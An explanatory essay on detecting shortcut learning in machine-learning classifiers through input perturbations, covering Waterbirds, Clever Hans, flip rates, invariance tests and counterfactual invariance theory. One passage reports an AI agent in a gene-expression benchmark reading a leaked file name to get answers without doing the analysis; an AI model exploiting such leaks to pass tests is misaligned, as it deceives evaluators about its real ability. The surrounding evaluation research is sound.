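# Detecting shortcuts by perturbing inputs, and what each kind of perturbation assumes

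## What a shortcut is and how a perturbation test looks for one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. Training adjusts it until its outputs match the labels people have given to example pictures, but nothing in the process specifies which parts of a picture it should use. For example, a classifier might be trained to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of vegetation, so the classifier can get most of the labels right from the background alone.

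In this task the scenery is a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that correlates with the label in the data but should not decide the answer to the task as intended. A landbird that flies over a lake is still a landbird. A *shortcut* is a model's reliance on a spurious feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) gives roughly this definition and uses the birds as its running example. It builds on *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defined shortcuts by performance, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions. The two definitions mostly pick out the same models, but the first depends on how a model works now, so a model can have a shortcut even if no one has found the conditions that make it fail.

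### Why held-out accuracy misses it

The standard way to test a classifier is to split the labelled data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Because the split is random, both parts contain roughly the same correlations. If water is correlated with waterbirds in the training photographs, it is about as strongly correlated with them in the held-out ones, and a model that uses the water scores well on both.

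In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on held-out pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures can't show which one the network learned. It had learned location, which the researchers found only when they broke the link between shape and position and accuracy fell to chance.

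The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of their photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A rule that used only the background would therefore be right on 95% of new images with the same mix, but wrong on every mismatched one. The table compares this imaginary rule with three networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to minimise average error, with different settings.

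| Model | Accuracy on images mixed as in training | Accuracy on the worst of the four bird-and-background groups |
|---|---|---|
| Background-only rule (calculated) | 95% | 0% |
| Network, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Network, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Network, training stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The three networks are within four points of each other in the middle column. In the last column, they range from one that is right more often than not to one that is hard to tell from the background-only rule. Sagawa and colleagues could compute the last column because they knew the background of every image and had put plenty of mismatched images in the test set. Someone with ordinary photographs usually has neither background labels nor plenty of mismatched images. Even with both, comparing groups means comparing different birds,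 and changing the background behind the same bird removes that difference. Researchers still use the dataset, and ordinary training still produces the shortcut. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports 52.3% accuracy on the worst group after training on a random selection of the images.

The strength of a correlation does not determine whether it is spurious. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey since published as *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2026), defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, meaning that the same attribute appears with several labels. Steinmann and colleagues object that a feature can match the label in every example and still be spurious. They seem right, and held-out data help least in that case. No example exists in which the feature and the label disagree, so someone has to make one.

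### Where spurious features come from, and who decides that they are spurious

Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Real waterbirds spend their time near water, so even a perfectly representative set of photographs would contain the link. Steinmann and colleagues call such correlations world-induced, and call those that arise from the way people collected the data sampling-induced. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a sampling-induced correlation in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images. About a fifth of its horse pictures carried a source tag, a line of text near the edge, and the tag was distinctive of horse pictures in that dataset.

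A shortcut's origin affects whether new data can help expose it. New horse photographs from another source would expose a model that depends on the tag. But in new bird photographs, however many, water would still mostly appear with waterbirds, so a model that depends on the background would usually still be right.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the intended task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own characteristics would be spurious. The photographs and the model could stay the same. Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder", and the labels alone do not convey it. If the model accepts text as well as images, the tester can at least state the intended solution. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious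 Backgrounds* (2026) gives a prompt for one such model, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, with instructions to identify the type of bird and ignore the background.

Statisticians use "spurious correlation" more narrowly, to mean a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few used that definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it held up on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it was socially harmful. These criteria often agree, as in their example of a pneumonia detector that had picked up the metal token that radiology technicians place at the edge of a chest X-ray. The token's position differed between hospitals, and so did the share of patients with pneumonia. The correlation is irrelevant to the task and does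 not hold up on new data, a physician would not use it, and relying on it could harm patients.

The water behind a gull is a less clear-cut case, because it is irrelevant to the task as set but would still help a model classify most new photographs correctly. A tester who cares only about accuracy on typical pictures may reasonably accept a model that relies on it. Perturbation tests usually count a feature as a shortcut if it is irrelevant to the task, because the tester needs to know the right answer after the feature has changed.

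### Clever Hans

The reasoning behind these tests is older than computers. In the early 1900s, the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse named Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed one condition at a time, as he describes in *Clever Hans*. He fitted the horse with large blinders and asked it to tap a given number of times. When Hans certainly could not see the questioner, he gave 2 right answers out of 35. When the questioner stepped forward into view, with the blinders still on, 89% of 56 answers were right, so the discomfort of the blinders could not explain the failures.

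The arithmetic failed in the same way. Von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human present knew the sum. The horse got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated each sum knowing the answer, it got 29 of 31 right. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head when the taps reached the right number, and the questioners did not know they were giving it. Pfungst then gave it on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and held still until the fourteenth tap, the horse answered 14.

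An earlier attempt nearly went wrong because the blinders were too small. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether the horse had peered round the edge. Von Osten counted those trials as "unseen", and by his count more than half of the unseen answers were right, so the horse seemed not to need its eyes.

### The procedure and its measures

In a *perturbation test*, the tester edits one feature of an input, runs the model on both versions and compares the outputs. For the bird classifier, the tester could cut a gull out of a lake scene, paste it into a forest and check whether the model still labels the bird "waterbird". Ideally, the two inputs form a *counterfactual pair*, which means they differ only in one feature and whatever that feature causes in the input. For example, removing the lake should also remove the gull's reflection.

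Bell and Wang note that machine-learning researchers usually work from a fixed snapshot of the world and cannot intervene on the things in it. Researchers can, however, intervene on the model's input as often as they like. They can therefore use edits to answer causal questions about the model even when nobody knows what caused the data.

Three measures summarise the comparison over many inputs. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ inputs, $x_i'$ for its edited version, $y_i$ for the correct label and $\hat y(x)$ for the label the model predicts. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The *flip rate* is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes after the edit:

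$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i)\neq \hat y(x_i')\big]$$

The *accuracy drop* is the accuracy before the edit minus the accuracy after it, on the understanding that the correct label stays the same:

$$\text{accuracy drop} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i)=y_i\big]-\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i')=y_i\big]\Big)$$

The *average effect* uses the model's score for one chosen label, $s(x)$, for example the probability it assigns to "waterbird". It is the mean change in that score when a feature is switched on or off and all else is held fixed:

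$$\text{average effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(s(x_i^{\text{on}})-s(x_i^{\text{off}})\Big)$$

The flip rate and the accuracy drop can differ greatly. A background swap flips every prediction of the rule that uses only the background, so the flip rate is 100% on any set of images. On images mixed as in the Waterbirds training set, accuracy falls from 95% to 5%, a drop of 90 points. On a set where half the birds of each type stand on the wrong background, accuracy is 50% both before and after the swap, so the drop is zero. The accuracy drop can never exceed the flip rate, but it is zero whenever as many answers turn right as turn wrong, however many predictions flip.

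The average effect captures changes in the score that are too small to change the label. If a score falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the label is still "waterbird" and the flip rate stays at zero. But the average effect can be zero even when a feature matters, if the feature raises the score on some inputs and lowers it on others. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw changes in both the score and the label in one model. Cutting the source tag out of horse pictures lowered its score for "horse", and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag from the horse pictures hardly changed the output of a second model with similarly high test accuracy.

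### When the output should stay the same and when it should change

A bird classifier's prediction should change when the bird is swapped but not when the background is. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) builds both expectations into CheckList, a toolkit for testing language models. In an *invariance test*, the edit preserves the correct label, so the prediction should not change. In a *directional expectation test*, the edit should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Neither test needs labelled data, because each compares the model's outputs before and after the edit. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

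Ribeiro and colleagues tested several systems, including Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative. In tweets addressed to airlines, changing a place name should not affect the judgement, but it did in 20.8% of cases. This failure rate is closely related to the flip rate. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but the score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

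A failed invariance test shows that the model responds to something it should ignore, and the tester knows what that is because they changed it. A failed directional test shows that the model ignores something it should use, but not what it relies on instead. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues had two research models judge whether pairs of questions were duplicates. When they changed a person's name in only one question of a pair, the models were wrong in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases. The models may have been matching the rest of the wording, but the test does not settle that. Most perturbation tests for shortcuts are therefore invariance tests, in which the tester changes a feature they already suspect the model of using.

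### Perturbation among the other ways of looking

Steinmann and colleagues sort methods for detecting shortcuts into four families, one of which is *perturbation*. Methods based on *model utility* use the fact that networks tend to learn easy features first. A deliberately weak network will often learn the shortcut, and the examples it gets wrong are likely to be those where the shortcut fails. *Explanation* methods compute which parts of an input contributed to an output, often as a heatmap, and a person then judges whether those parts are legitimate. *Causal analysis* estimates the effect of a suspect feature, using either knowledge of how the data came about or data in which somebody has intervened. In practice, researchers combine these methods. Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the source tag in heatmaps, then used the cutting and pasting to confirm it.

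In this scheme, perturbations can be manual, semi-automated or fully automated. For a manual perturbation, an expert uses knowledge of the field to choose the edit, such as adding or removing sound artefacts to test a detector of faked voices. For a semi-automated one, a person decides what to vary and a generative model does much of the editing, such as altering parts of a picture to test whether answers to questions about it stay consistent. A fully automated procedure works through the edits by itself. One example removes band after band of spatial frequencies (fine or coarse detail) from images and ranks the bands by how much the model's error grows. The categories reflect how much work a person has to do, which has little bearing on how far to trust the result. Even in the automated example, a person first decided to remove frequency bands.

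Steinmann and colleagues complain that the assumptions behind detection methods are "rarely made explicit", which makes it hard to judge what a method can do. Their examples come from the other three families: shortcuts are easier to learn than relevant features, explanations can reveal shortcuts, and interventional data exist. For perturbation tests, they mention only that a person must choose the features. But a changed prediction is evidence of a shortcut only if the feature should not affect the answer and the edit actually changes that feature, changes nothing else the model responds to, and leaves an input of a kind the model should be able to handle. If the prediction stays the same, that is evidence against a shortcut only if the edits and inputs tried would have revealed one.

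## What must be true for a changed prediction to reveal a shortcut

Those conditions amount to five assumptions. When one fails, the tester may see a shortcut the model does not have (a false alarm) or miss one it does have.

| Assumption | What it requires | Usual result when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | The changed feature should not bear on the answer, so the tester knows the correct label after the change | False alarm |
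| Effectiveness | The edit really changes or removes the feature it targets | Missed shortcut |
| Isolation | The edit changes nothing else that the model responds to | False alarm |
| Familiarity | The edited input is still of a kind the model should be able to handle | False alarm |
| Coverage | The edits and inputs tried would have revealed the reliance if it existed | Missed shortcut |

A perturbation can also hide a real shortcut. Suppose a tester replaces the lake behind a gull with a forest, and the new picture is darker than the original. If darkness pushes the classifier towards "waterbird", it can offset the effect of removing the lake, leaving the prediction unchanged even though the classifier relies on the lake.

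### Irrelevance

In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) replaced a pronoun in each of a set of online comments with the names of well-known people and recorded how two models' scores changed. One model, which rates toxicity from 0 to 1, gives 0.90 to "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 to "I hate Rihanna", although the name should make no difference. But as Prabhakaran and colleagues point out, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores, so counting that difference as a failure would be a false alarm. They argue that trends over a collection of comments still indicate bias. That seems reasonable as long as the correct score depends on who is named in only a few of the comments.

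For some features the assumption fails most of the time. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In common training data for this task, words such as "not" correlate with contradiction, so researchers often call them spurious features. But Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that even an ideal model must use them. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so a model that changes its answer is correct.

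Two probabilities describe how a feature relates to the correct label. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Both are low for a director's name in a film review, so a tester can swap names and expect the same answer. "Not" has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. Removing "not" can't reveal whether a model uses the shortcut of answering "contradiction" whenever the word appears, because models with and without the shortcut both change their answers.

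The tester therefore has to keep the word and change the rest of the sentence, which creates new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues encountered them when studying another feature, the overlap in wording between the two sentences. On high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, the language model RoBERTa-large got 93.6% right in ordinary data but 56.2% in HANS, a purpose-built test set. HANS uses constructions that are rare in the training data, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the failures may come from the model's weak grasp of grammar rather than from a shortcut.

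Label statistics can't show whether a feature is irrelevant. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, demonstrates this with an artificial grammar for restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, even though swapping the dish never changes a sentence's sentiment. If "is" and "isn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, neither word predicts the label, yet swapping them reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that someone has to supply knowledge of the task to determine which features are irrelevant.

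### Effectiveness, isolation and familiarity

If a tester blurs a photographer's tag but leaves it faintly legible, a model that depends on the tag may keep giving the same answer, so the tester misses the shortcut. *Effectiveness* can also fail in less visible ways. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests of AI agents that analyse gene-expression data. The researchers edit the data, for example by moving a gene's expression to another type of cell, and check that the agent's answer changes accordingly. But the data files also contain precomputed summaries, which would still show the original values after an edit, so the researchers recompute the relevant statistic on every file and accept an edit only if the result is what it should be.

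The same project had a problem with *isolation*. During development, one agent learned from a file name stored in a compressed file's header that two genes had been swapped. Such an agent can give the right answer without analysing the expression data. The researchers now write every file, including the unedited original, with the same program, so that the versions differ only in the evidence.

Edits to images are harder to check. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, used a generative model to change the patient's self-reported race in chest X-rays while trying to preserve the anatomy and signs of disease. A check of the edited images found the intended race in 89% to 94% of them, depending on the dataset and the group. To measure how often their test gives the wrong verdict, Ma and colleagues also ran it on 1,000 models trained on artificial data, where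 they could calculate the correct verdict. The test flagged 96.1% of the biased models, but also 22.0% of those that responded to the attribute little or not at all. Some of the flags in this second group may have been correct, because it included models that responded to the attribute in up to a fifth of cases. On the real X-rays, the false-alarm rate was about 15%, but Ma and colleagues used the same generative model to decide which classifiers were biased, so its errors could affect both the test's verdicts and the labels used to score them.

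*Familiarity* fails when, for example, a tester cuts a bird out of a photograph and leaves a black hole. The classifier wasn't trained on pictures like this, so its answer may change because of the hole. Edits to text can also produce implausible cases. If a medical note mentions a pregnancy and the tester changes only the patient's sex, the note now describes a pregnant man, and the diagnosis may change because of the contradiction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) raises this problem for a method that changes one concept at a time, because concepts are often correlated. Removing the pregnancy as well would change two things at once, so isolation would fail instead.

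### An invented example: 18% against 12%

A tester has 1,000 bird photographs and a classifier with two labels. The tester cuts out each bird and pastes it onto the other type of background. This changes 180 predictions, a flip rate of 18%. The cut leaves a visible edge around the bird, so the tester also pastes each bird onto a new background of the original type, which leaves the same edge. This control edit changes 120 predictions, or 12%.

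The tester can't conclude that the classifier relies on the background in 18% of the photographs, since the control edit alone changes 12% of predictions. Subtracting one figure from the other gives only a lower bound, because the 120 photographs whose predictions change under the control edit need not be among the 180. The two edited versions of a photograph get different labels in 60 cases if all 120 are among the 180, and in 300 cases if none are. So, with the edge present, changing the type of background changes between 6% and 30% of predictions. To find the exact figure, the tester has to compare the labels of the two edited versions of each photograph.

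For the same reason, equal flip rates would not rule out a shortcut, because even if both edits changed 180 predictions, they might have changed different ones. The calculation also assumes that the control has the same side effects as the real edit. With far fewer photographs, the tester would need a statistical test to rule out chance. Controls don't always involve an edit. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first checks whether a model wrongly predicts a label more often when an associated cue is present than when it is absent.

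### An invented example: two redundant cues

Another classifier has learned to predict "waterbird" whenever a photograph has water in the background or a photographer's tag in the corner. The tester has 100 photographs of landbirds that contain both cues, and the classifier responds the same way to all of them.

| Version of the photograph | Score for "waterbird" | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
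| Water and tag present | 0.9 | Waterbird |
| Water removed | 0.9 | Waterbird |
| Tag removed | 0.9 | Waterbird |
| Both removed | 0.1 | Landbird |

Removing the water gives a flip rate and an average effect of zero, and so does removing the tag. A tester who stopped there would conclude that the classifier uses neither shortcut, although its wrong answers depend entirely on them. Every edit was effective and isolated, so *coverage* was the only assumption that failed.

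If 10 of the 100 photographs had no tag, removing the water would flip the predictions for only those 10. The tester might take the 10% flip rate for a weak dependence on water, when it would reflect how often the tag is missing.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes the general criticism that changing one feature at a time misses interactions between features. Removing features in combination would address this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten suspected features form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size. Starting from photographs with neither cue and adding one can take fewer tests. In this example, adding either the water or the tag would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9. If a classifier needs both cues together, adding one would not reveal the reliance, but removing either from a photograph with both would.

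### When averages and flips disagree

Averaging the change in score over many inputs can also hide reliance that the individual changes reveal. Suppose an edit raises the score for "waterbird" from 0.3 to 0.7 in half of the photographs and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 in the other half. Every prediction flips, but the average change is zero because the increases and decreases cancel. Averaging the absolute changes instead gives 0.4.

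When Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced a pronoun with a given name in Reddit comments, the average toxicity score changed little, rising by just over 0.03 for some names and falling by almost 0.02 for others. Yet they estimate that, among comments the model labels toxic before or after the edit, roughly 10% to 40% could change label, depending on the threshold. (This differs from the flip rate, which counts all comments.) One possible reason for the gap is that increases and decreases in individual scores cancel out in the average. Another is that even a small shift can change the label when a score is close to the threshold.

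Changes in labels can cancel out, just as changes in scores can. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) tests a classifier that labels faces as smiling (1) or not smiling (0), and averages the new label minus the old one. This average is zero if as many faces change to "smiling" as change to "not smiling", so the paper also counts the changes in each direction separately.

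Sometimes the cancellation is informative. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) study detectors that give each image a probability of being AI-generated. If compressing an image destroys the traces that a detector needs, the probability should rise for real images and fall for generated ones, so the average shifts for the two classes should have opposite signs. If the detector has learned to treat compression itself as a sign of one class, both shifts should go in the same direction. Ricker and colleagues trained three detectors to check this. The table gives shifts averaged over many levels of compression.

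| Images in training | Shift on real images | Shift on generated images | Combined sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random levels | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Real ones compressed, generated ones not | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Generated ones compressed, real ones not | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

The combined value is the size of the sum of the two shifts at each level, averaged over the levels. It clearly separates the two detectors with a planted shortcut from the first detector. A low value is weaker evidence, because shifts could cancel out among the real images or among the generated ones.

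When a model's output is a continuous score, Ma and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of scores, not just the mean. Even this comparison would show no difference in the invented example, because half of the scores are 0.3 and half are 0.7 both before and after the edit. The tester can see the change only by comparing each photograph with its own edited version.

### Counterfactual invariance

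Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal definition in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct label, $f$ the model, and $Z$ another variable that may affect the input but should not influence the prediction. For example, if the model predicts star ratings from film reviews, $Z$ could be the film's genre.

Next, $X(z)$ is the input that would have existed if $Z$ had had the value $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A review of a romance might mention Hugh Grant. If the film had been a comedy, the same review might have mentioned Adam Sandler. Only one of the two texts exists, and the other is a potential input. The model is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if it gives the same output for both:

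$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

The equation has to hold for all values $z$ and $z'$, and for all inputs except a set with probability zero. A perturbation test checks the equation on a sample of edited inputs, and the flip rate estimates how often it fails.

In this notation, the irrelevance assumption concerns the choice of $Z$, which *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes as a property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label. Effectiveness and isolation concern whether the edited input is $X(z')$. Nobody can observe $X(z')$, so whoever makes the edit has to guess it. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) studied automated editors that infer the most likely context of an input, and showed that training on their edits may fail to make a model invariant.

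When a test changes a personal attribute such as race, it may not be clear what the edit should include. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, imagine a Black defendant named Bob who is being assessed for his risk of reoffending. A White Bob might be one born to White parents, or one whose parents were born to White parents, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Two testers could therefore make different edits and both call them a change of race. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) makes a related point about birth sex, which can affect a medical image in several ways. An invariance test is valid only if the tester has correctly decided which of those effects the model should ignore.

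### What invariance implies for ordinary data

Veitch and colleagues also asked how an invariant model would behave on unedited data. That depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

In their *causal* example, the model uses the text of a product review to predict how many "helpful" votes it received. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. $Z$ is the review's sentiment, which the tester changes by turning "Great shoes!" into "Bad shoes!". Sentiment and helpfulness may be associated because of *confounding*, meaning they have a common cause. For instance, books may get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers may be more likely to mark reviews as helpful.

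The film reviews are the *anti-causal* example. The writer has an opinion, expressed in the star rating, and writes the text to explain it, so the label causes the text. Genre and rating may be associated because of *selection*. Suppose the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many. In this dataset, horror films have high ratings, even if horror films in general do not.

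Theorem 3.2 of the paper lists what must be true if $f$ is counterfactually invariant. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and $\mid Y$ means "among cases with the same label".

- In the anti-causal case, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. Among films with the same star rating, the predicted ratings have the same distribution for every genre.
- In the causal case with confounding but no selection, $f(X) \perp Z$. Predicted helpfulness has the same distribution for positive and negative reviews.
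- In the causal case with selection but no confounding, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, provided that the association is *purely spurious*. This means that once you know $Z$ and the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect, the rest of the text carries no further information about the label.

The proof relies on the fact that an invariant model can use only the parts of the text that $Z$ does not affect. In the film example, those parts are associated with genre only through the star rating, so the association disappears among films with the same rating. In the confounded causal case, the theorem assumes that those parts have no association with $Z$. This assumption is strong because book reviews differ from shoe reviews in more than sentiment. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that where it fails, a model trained to meet the condition discards more information than it needs to.

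The tester can check these conditions without editing any inputs, as long as the data include $Z$ or a stand-in for it, such as genre labels. A model that fails the right condition is not invariant, but a model that meets it may not be invariant either.

### Why the conditions are necessary but not sufficient

The conditions concern distributions, but invariance requires the prediction on each input to stay the same when $Z$ changes. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) illustrates the difference with an example that amounts to tossing two coins. $Z$ is the first toss, and the outcome is 1 if the two tosses differ and 0 if they match. The outcome is 1 half of the time whatever $Z$ is, so it is independent of $Z$. But turning over the first coin always changes the outcome. A model that behaved like this would meet the condition even though its flip rate was 100%.

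Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often the outcome would change. Their formula for yes-or-no outcomes gives the range of flip rates consistent with the data. If a model outputs "yes" for half of the inputs at both values of $Z$, its flip rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. If it outputs "yes" for 10% of the inputs at both values, the range is 0 to 20%, and the upper limit is lower only because "yes" is rarer.

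Veitch and colleagues note that independence can also arise when $Z$ does affect the prediction, if the data lack some values of $Z$ or the analysis omits a common cause of $Z$ and the text.

Later work narrows the gap by adding assumptions. In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2024) prove a sufficient condition for a weaker kind of invariance, which requires only that the distribution of predictions stay the same among cases with the same observed features. Their result also requires knowing which variables cause which, and assuming that the hidden influences behind observed values can be worked out from those values. Anthis and Veitch assume that no causal effects cancel exactly, which rules out the coin example. Under that assumption, comparing groups is enough in some settings to test invariance to a protected attribute such as race. The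 assumption seems riskier for a model trained to produce equal results across groups, since that training may create the cancellation.

In experiments by Veitch and colleagues, training a model to meet the right condition made it more invariant. In one experiment, they attached a marker for $Z$ to common words such as "the" in product reviews, then swapped the markers to produce exact counterfactual pairs. Training BERT, a language model, with the condition that fits anti-causal data reduced the flip rate to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the wrong condition. In another, they tested models on real reviews by swapping positive and negative adjectives. Training with the wrong condition on anti-causal data made these models more sensitive to the swaps.

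A flip rate of exactly zero may be an unrealistic requirement. Fawkes and Evans prove that when all variables are discrete, a model can almost never be invariant if it uses anything that $Z$ affects. If $Z$ affects every part of the input, the only invariant model is one that always gives the same answer.

### When invariance means good performance on new data

Theorem 4.2 connects invariance to accuracy. The training data and the new data must have the same causal structure and the same mix of labels, and differ only in confounding or selection. For example, books might be rare in the training data and common later, or the training data might include only films with many reviews while the model has to handle all films. Now consider all counterfactually invariant models, and choose the one with the lowest average error on the training distribution. Veitch and colleagues prove that it also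 has the lowest average error of all invariant models on the new distribution, if one of these conditions holds:

- The data are anti-causal.
- The data are causal, with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The data are causal, with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the confounder adds to the effect of the text without changing it.

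The theorem compares invariant models only with each other. A model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test but is useless, so passing guarantees nothing unless the model also does well on the training distribution. The best invariant model can also be worse than one that is not invariant. In an example from the paper, the input is 1 when both $Y$ and $Z$ are 1, and 0 otherwise. An invariant model has to ignore this input, even though an input of 1 guarantees that the label is 1. Veitch and his co-authors show that if the association is purely spurious and every value of $Z$ in the data occurs with more than one label, the best invariant model has the smallest worst-case error of any model over the new distributions that the theorem allows.

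Veitch and colleagues tested the prediction using the helpfulness of real product reviews. They built training data in which 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones were helpful, then varied those shares in the test data. When 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones were helpful, a model with ordinary training did worse than chance. Models trained to meet the matching independence condition did better on such shifted data but somewhat worse on data like their training data, where the correlation with sentiment still helped.

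## Transformations that should not matter

One way to protect the irrelevance assumption is to choose a change that everybody agrees does not affect the correct answer. Turning down the bass on a recording, for example, doesn't remove the singer. *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) turns this idea into a test for software that labels and searches music. A "horse", named after Clever Hans, is a system that appears to perform a remarkable feat but works by using irrelevant characteristics of the data. In a message to colleagues, *On horses in MIR* (2014), Sturm added that a horse may still be useful, depending on what people need it for.

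Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) argue in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* that quirks of a dataset can produce a score far above chance. Researchers in this field had often argued that such a score shows that a system has learned something relevant to the task. In GTZAN, a widely used collection of music in ten genres, all 100 excerpts labelled "pop" come from four artists, so a system might recognise the artists instead of the genre. When Kereliuk and colleagues removed faulty files and kept each artist's recordings on one side of the train-test split, one system's accuracy fell from 81% to 49%.

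### The two conditions

*On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* (Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues, 2014) formalizes the method for systems that attach text labels, or tags, to recordings. It defines a transformation of the test recordings as *irrelevant* if the transformation meets two conditions.

The first is that anyone who would give the original recording a certain tag would also give the transformed version the same tag. Gouyon and colleagues call such versions "perceptually indistinguishable", but this definition allows audible differences that don't affect the tag.

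The second is that the transformation causes no *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of inputs differs between training and testing while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a system trained on studio recordings and tested on phone recordings of concerts might fail because the sound is unfamiliar, regardless of what it had learned about music.

These conditions correspond to the irrelevance and familiarity assumptions. Whether a transformation meets the irrelevance assumption depends on the tag. Changing the balance of frequencies doesn't affect whether somebody sings on a recording, but it can affect whether the recording is "hi-fi" or "low-fi". Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019) make the same point about tempo in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*. Tempo can legitimately help to identify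 a dance style, since it limits which steps are feasible, but a rhythmic pattern stays the same when the music speeds up a little.

### Deflation and inflation

*Deflation* tries to lower a system's score using only irrelevant transformations:

1. Run the system on the test recordings and list those it tags correctly.
2. Generate a random transformation.
3. Apply it to the original version of every recording on the list, so that distortions do not accumulate over the rounds.
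4. Run the system again. Keep the transformed versions that it now tags wrongly, and return to step 2 with those it still tags correctly.
5. Stop when the score is no longer significantly better than guessing.

*Inflation* does the reverse. The tester transforms the recordings the system tags wrongly, keeps each version the system then tags correctly, and stops when the score is nearly perfect.

To decide when a score is consistent with guessing, Gouyon and colleagues compare the system with an imaginary one that ignores the music and answers "vocals" with probability $p$. Suppose the test set has $n_v$ recordings with vocals and $n_o$ without, and the real system gets $x$ and $y$ of them right. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the numbers that the imaginary system gets right. The tester calculates

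$$\max_{0\le p\le 1} P(X\ge x)\,P(Y\ge y),\qquad X\sim \mathrm{Bin}(n_v,p),\quad Y\sim \mathrm{Bin}(n_o,1-p)$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is the distribution of the number of successes in $n$ independent tries. If the result is above 0.01, the score counts as consistent with guessing. Because the formula allows any $p$, a system that always answers "vocals" counts as guessing even if most of the recordings have vocals. But a small test set may not be enough to distinguish a weak system from a guesser, so deflation can stop before the system is at chance.

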